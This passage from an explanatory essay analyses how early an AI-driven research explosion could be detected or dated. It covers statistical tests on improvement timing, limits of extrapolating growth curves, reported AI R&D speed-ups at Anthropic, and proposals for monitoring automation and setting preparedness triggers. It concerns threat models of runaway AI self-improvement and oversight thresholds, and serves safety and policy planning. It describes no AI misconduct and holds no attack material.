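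While researchers wait for an improvement, the expected time left doesn't fall, so the forecast date slips by a day every day. When the first doubling arrives, the date suddenly moves 4.5 months earlier. People who see the date recede for months at a time might well conclude that the forecasters had been wrong.

Li and colleagues consider a government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready in time. They calculate that it has to start while the expected wait for a doubling is still at least 5.6 months, when the blow-up is on average almost two years away. Their example begins with a wait of 4.5 months, which is already too late for a 95% chance.

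How much of this applies to AI depends on h. If improvements are 1% each, the standard deviation is only about 4% of the time left. That percentage stays the same as the time left shrinks, but an error this small would matter to few planners.

### When ε is uncertain too

Now suppose that ε is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.78, with an average of 0.39. Ignoring the random waits, the median time to the blow-up is still just under 17 months. But there is a 7% chance that it takes more than ten years, a 0.7% chance that it takes more than a hundred and a 0.07% chance that it takes more than a thousand. Waits ten times as long are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the average. These additions never end, so the average wait is infinite, even though every value of ε above zero leads to a blow-up.

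Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever values of ε just above zero are possible, in the sense that the probability density there is positive. They illustrate it with a published estimate of r whose 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09. A distribution fitted to that interval puts the chance of an explosion at 74%. If there is one, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Putting these figures together gives:

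| Time to blow-up once AI does all the research | Probability |
|---|---|
| Within 17.3 months | 37% |
| From 17.3 months to 5 years | 26% |
| More than 5 years | 11% |
| Never | 26% |

Li and colleagues stress that this distribution is an illustration and that they have not validated the interval behind it. Still, the table is a better summary than any single date. In this distribution, the average wait is infinite even though the chance of a blow-up within a year and a half is more than one in three.

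Unlike the luck of future waits, uncertainty about ε can shrink as evidence comes in. The difficulty is how much evidence it takes.

### How many improvements it takes to see the acceleration

Li and colleagues imagine an idealized observer who must decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady or an accelerating rate. The observer sees each improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate, and knows the exact factor by which each improvement would raise the rate if growth were accelerating. The observer decides once, after n improvements, and must have at most a 5% chance of error whichever answer is true.

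If growth is accelerating, each improvement multiplies the rate by e^ℓ, where

ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

After k improvements the logarithm of the rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that, (kℓ)². The early waits therefore reveal almost nothing. Adding up all n waits gives a total of about

S = ℓ²n³/3

The chance of error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds √S/2. For an error of 5%, √S/2 has to be 1.645, and solving for n gives

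n = (12 × 1.645²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3) = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

With ε = 0.39, ℓ is 0.270 for doublings and n is 7.6, so the observer needs 8 doublings. For improvements of 5% each, ℓ is 0.019 and n is about 45.

The formula is accurate only when improvements are very small, so Li and colleagues also computed exact numbers for several improvement sizes. The formula's results are one or two too low. Li and colleagues give no exact number for 5% improvements, so the 46 in the table is an estimate based on the other rows.

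| Size of each improvement | Formula | Exact number | Growth in A by then | Average months gone | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129.2 | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 44.8 | about 46 | 9-fold | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 28.6 | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 7.6 | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |

With doublings, the formula's 8 improvements take 88% of the expected time, and the exact 9 take 91%. There is then a 90% probability that the observer has between 0.9 and 2.8 months left. By that point research is running about eleven times as fast as at the start, so a statistical test would hardly be necessary. With 1% improvements, the same test succeeds while most of the time is still ahead. Smaller steps therefore make the explosion easier to date and to detect early.

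Real observers are worse off. If observers don't know the starting rate, Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that they need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If each improvement is a doubling, that would be about 12 improvements, with roughly three weeks left. If observers don't know ε either, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a small enough ε can't be distinguished from zero. And someone who repeats the test after every improvement, as a real monitor would, gets a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

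They would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Someone counting new ideas could reasonably count the 719 remaining manuscripts, the 372 families, or only the important results, which are far fewer. A company's record of experiments and model changes would raise the same problem.

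However, the limit applies only to observers who rely on the timing of improvements. A company also knows what caused each one. If its researchers can see that AI found most of the recent improvements, they don't have to wait to infer this from the pace.

### What a finite record cannot settle

The observer in this test chooses between only two formulas. Ord points out that without such a restriction, no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out a blow-up.

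Measurements made so far can't determine whether A will blow up, because they don't cover growth above today's level. Even if they fit dA/dt = kA^1.39 perfectly, A will grow exponentially and never blow up if dA/dt is merely proportional to A from here on. A perfect exponential so far doesn't rule out a blow-up either, since dA/dt could follow A² above today's level, as it does after a sharp switch.

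Rising growth rates don't show that growth is hyperbolic either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite at every date, though someone used to the standard economic models might take it for a hyperbola.

Ord adds that the models are extremely sensitive near the border between exploding and not exploding, while measurements of AI capability are rough. A forecaster could therefore learn very little from measuring an exponent of 1.05.

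This argument is decisive against claims to have read a date for infinity from a chart, but weaker against more modest forecasts. A forecast of a thousandfold rise needs the formula to hold only over that range, and the first table shows how much less it depends on ε. Such a forecast still assumes that the formula holds at levels no AI has reached, and that assumption could fail, as the one behind the 1960 population forecast did.

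### The trace of a smooth handover

If the handover is smooth, observers can measure a rise in growth before parity. In the worked comparison, when AI's contribution was added to that of humans, growth was 10% above its old rate more than five years before the blow-up, compared with two years under the sharp switch.

A variant of the same statistical test gives a rough idea of whether anyone would notice a 10% change. Suppose that each improvement raises A by 1%, that A doubles every 18 months with humans alone, and that the pace then rises by a fixed percentage. The observer again knows both possible rates and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction.

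| Rise in the pace | Improvements needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,200 | 23 years |
| 50% | about 66 | 11 months |
| 100% | about 23 | 3 months |

Noise would hide a 10% rise for decades, so anyone who watches only the trend would miss most of the extra warning time in the worked comparison. In a real handover the pace would keep rising, so the change would be detectable sooner. But the trend would probably not show it clearly until AI had sped up research by about half.

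Anthropic seems to have passed that point. The doubling that METR estimated appeared within about a year, and the published figures rose quickly as newer models were added. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. Infobae notes that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Outsiders see such models late or not at all. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time. So how early a warning comes depends on who has access to the data as well as on how smooth the handover is.

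A measured speed-up still has to be turned into a date. Assume that AI's contribution adds to that of humans and that research is now s times as fast as with humans alone. Extending the additive model to any exponent gives

time left = ln(s/(s − 1))/(εg)

where g is again the growth rate with humans alone. METR thought the true speed-up at Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With g at 0.462 a year, as in Kendiukhov's example, the time left in years is:

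| Speed-up so far | ε = 1 | ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

These times show how much the best measurement now available would narrow the range of forecasts if the additive model were right. They are not forecasts for Anthropic, because its g is unknown and its earlier pace already included some help from AI. The longest time is nine times the shortest, and uncertainty about the speed-up contributes slightly more to that spread than the choice between these two exponents. A more precise estimate of the speed-up would therefore be useful even if ε remained uncertain.

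### Measuring the loop instead of the curve

Several researchers would rather measure the feedback directly than wait for it to show up in a trend. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how their researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, how they allocate computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to capital. They argue that benchmarks are a poor substitute because most test software engineering and leave out the choice of what to research. They recommend using several measures together because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

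Records of this kind could reveal a handover long before the trend does. When AI takes over a tenth of the work in the 100-day research project described earlier, the project speeds up by at most 11%, which would be almost invisible in the growth rate. A record of researchers' working time could show the handover within months.

But the amount of work AI does doesn't show how much it helps. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down, but they believed it was making them faster. METR later criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Randomised trials are more reliable, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they take much more effort.

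None of these measures gives ε. Burtsev comes closest to explaining how to get it, by estimating the generation time and the three quantities that make up the reproduction number. The telling sign would be that each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. The drawback is that these estimates have to come from successive development cycles, so with six-month cycles, two years of careful measurement would yield four data points.

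Generation times are easier to record, and they are useful for checking any forecast. Suppose someone predicts that A will rise a thousandfold in two years, while each round of improvement takes six months. Only four rounds fit into that time, so each would have to multiply A by about 5.6. If recent rounds have only doubled A, the prediction requires much shorter rounds or much larger gains. Outsiders could see whether either was happening if a company reported how long each round took and how much it increased A.

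*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published measures of productivity, of AI's role in development and of its ability to oversee its AI agents, but has not proposed values at which they would trigger limits. The result on remaining time suggests one way to set such values. Li and colleagues recommend tying plans to the current expected doubling time instead of a calendar date. An organisation that needs twelve months to prepare could commit to starting when the expected doubling time falls to 5.6 months, without having to predict the blow-up. The 5.6-month figure assumes doubling-sized improvements and ε = 0.39, and a higher ε would mean starting sooner.
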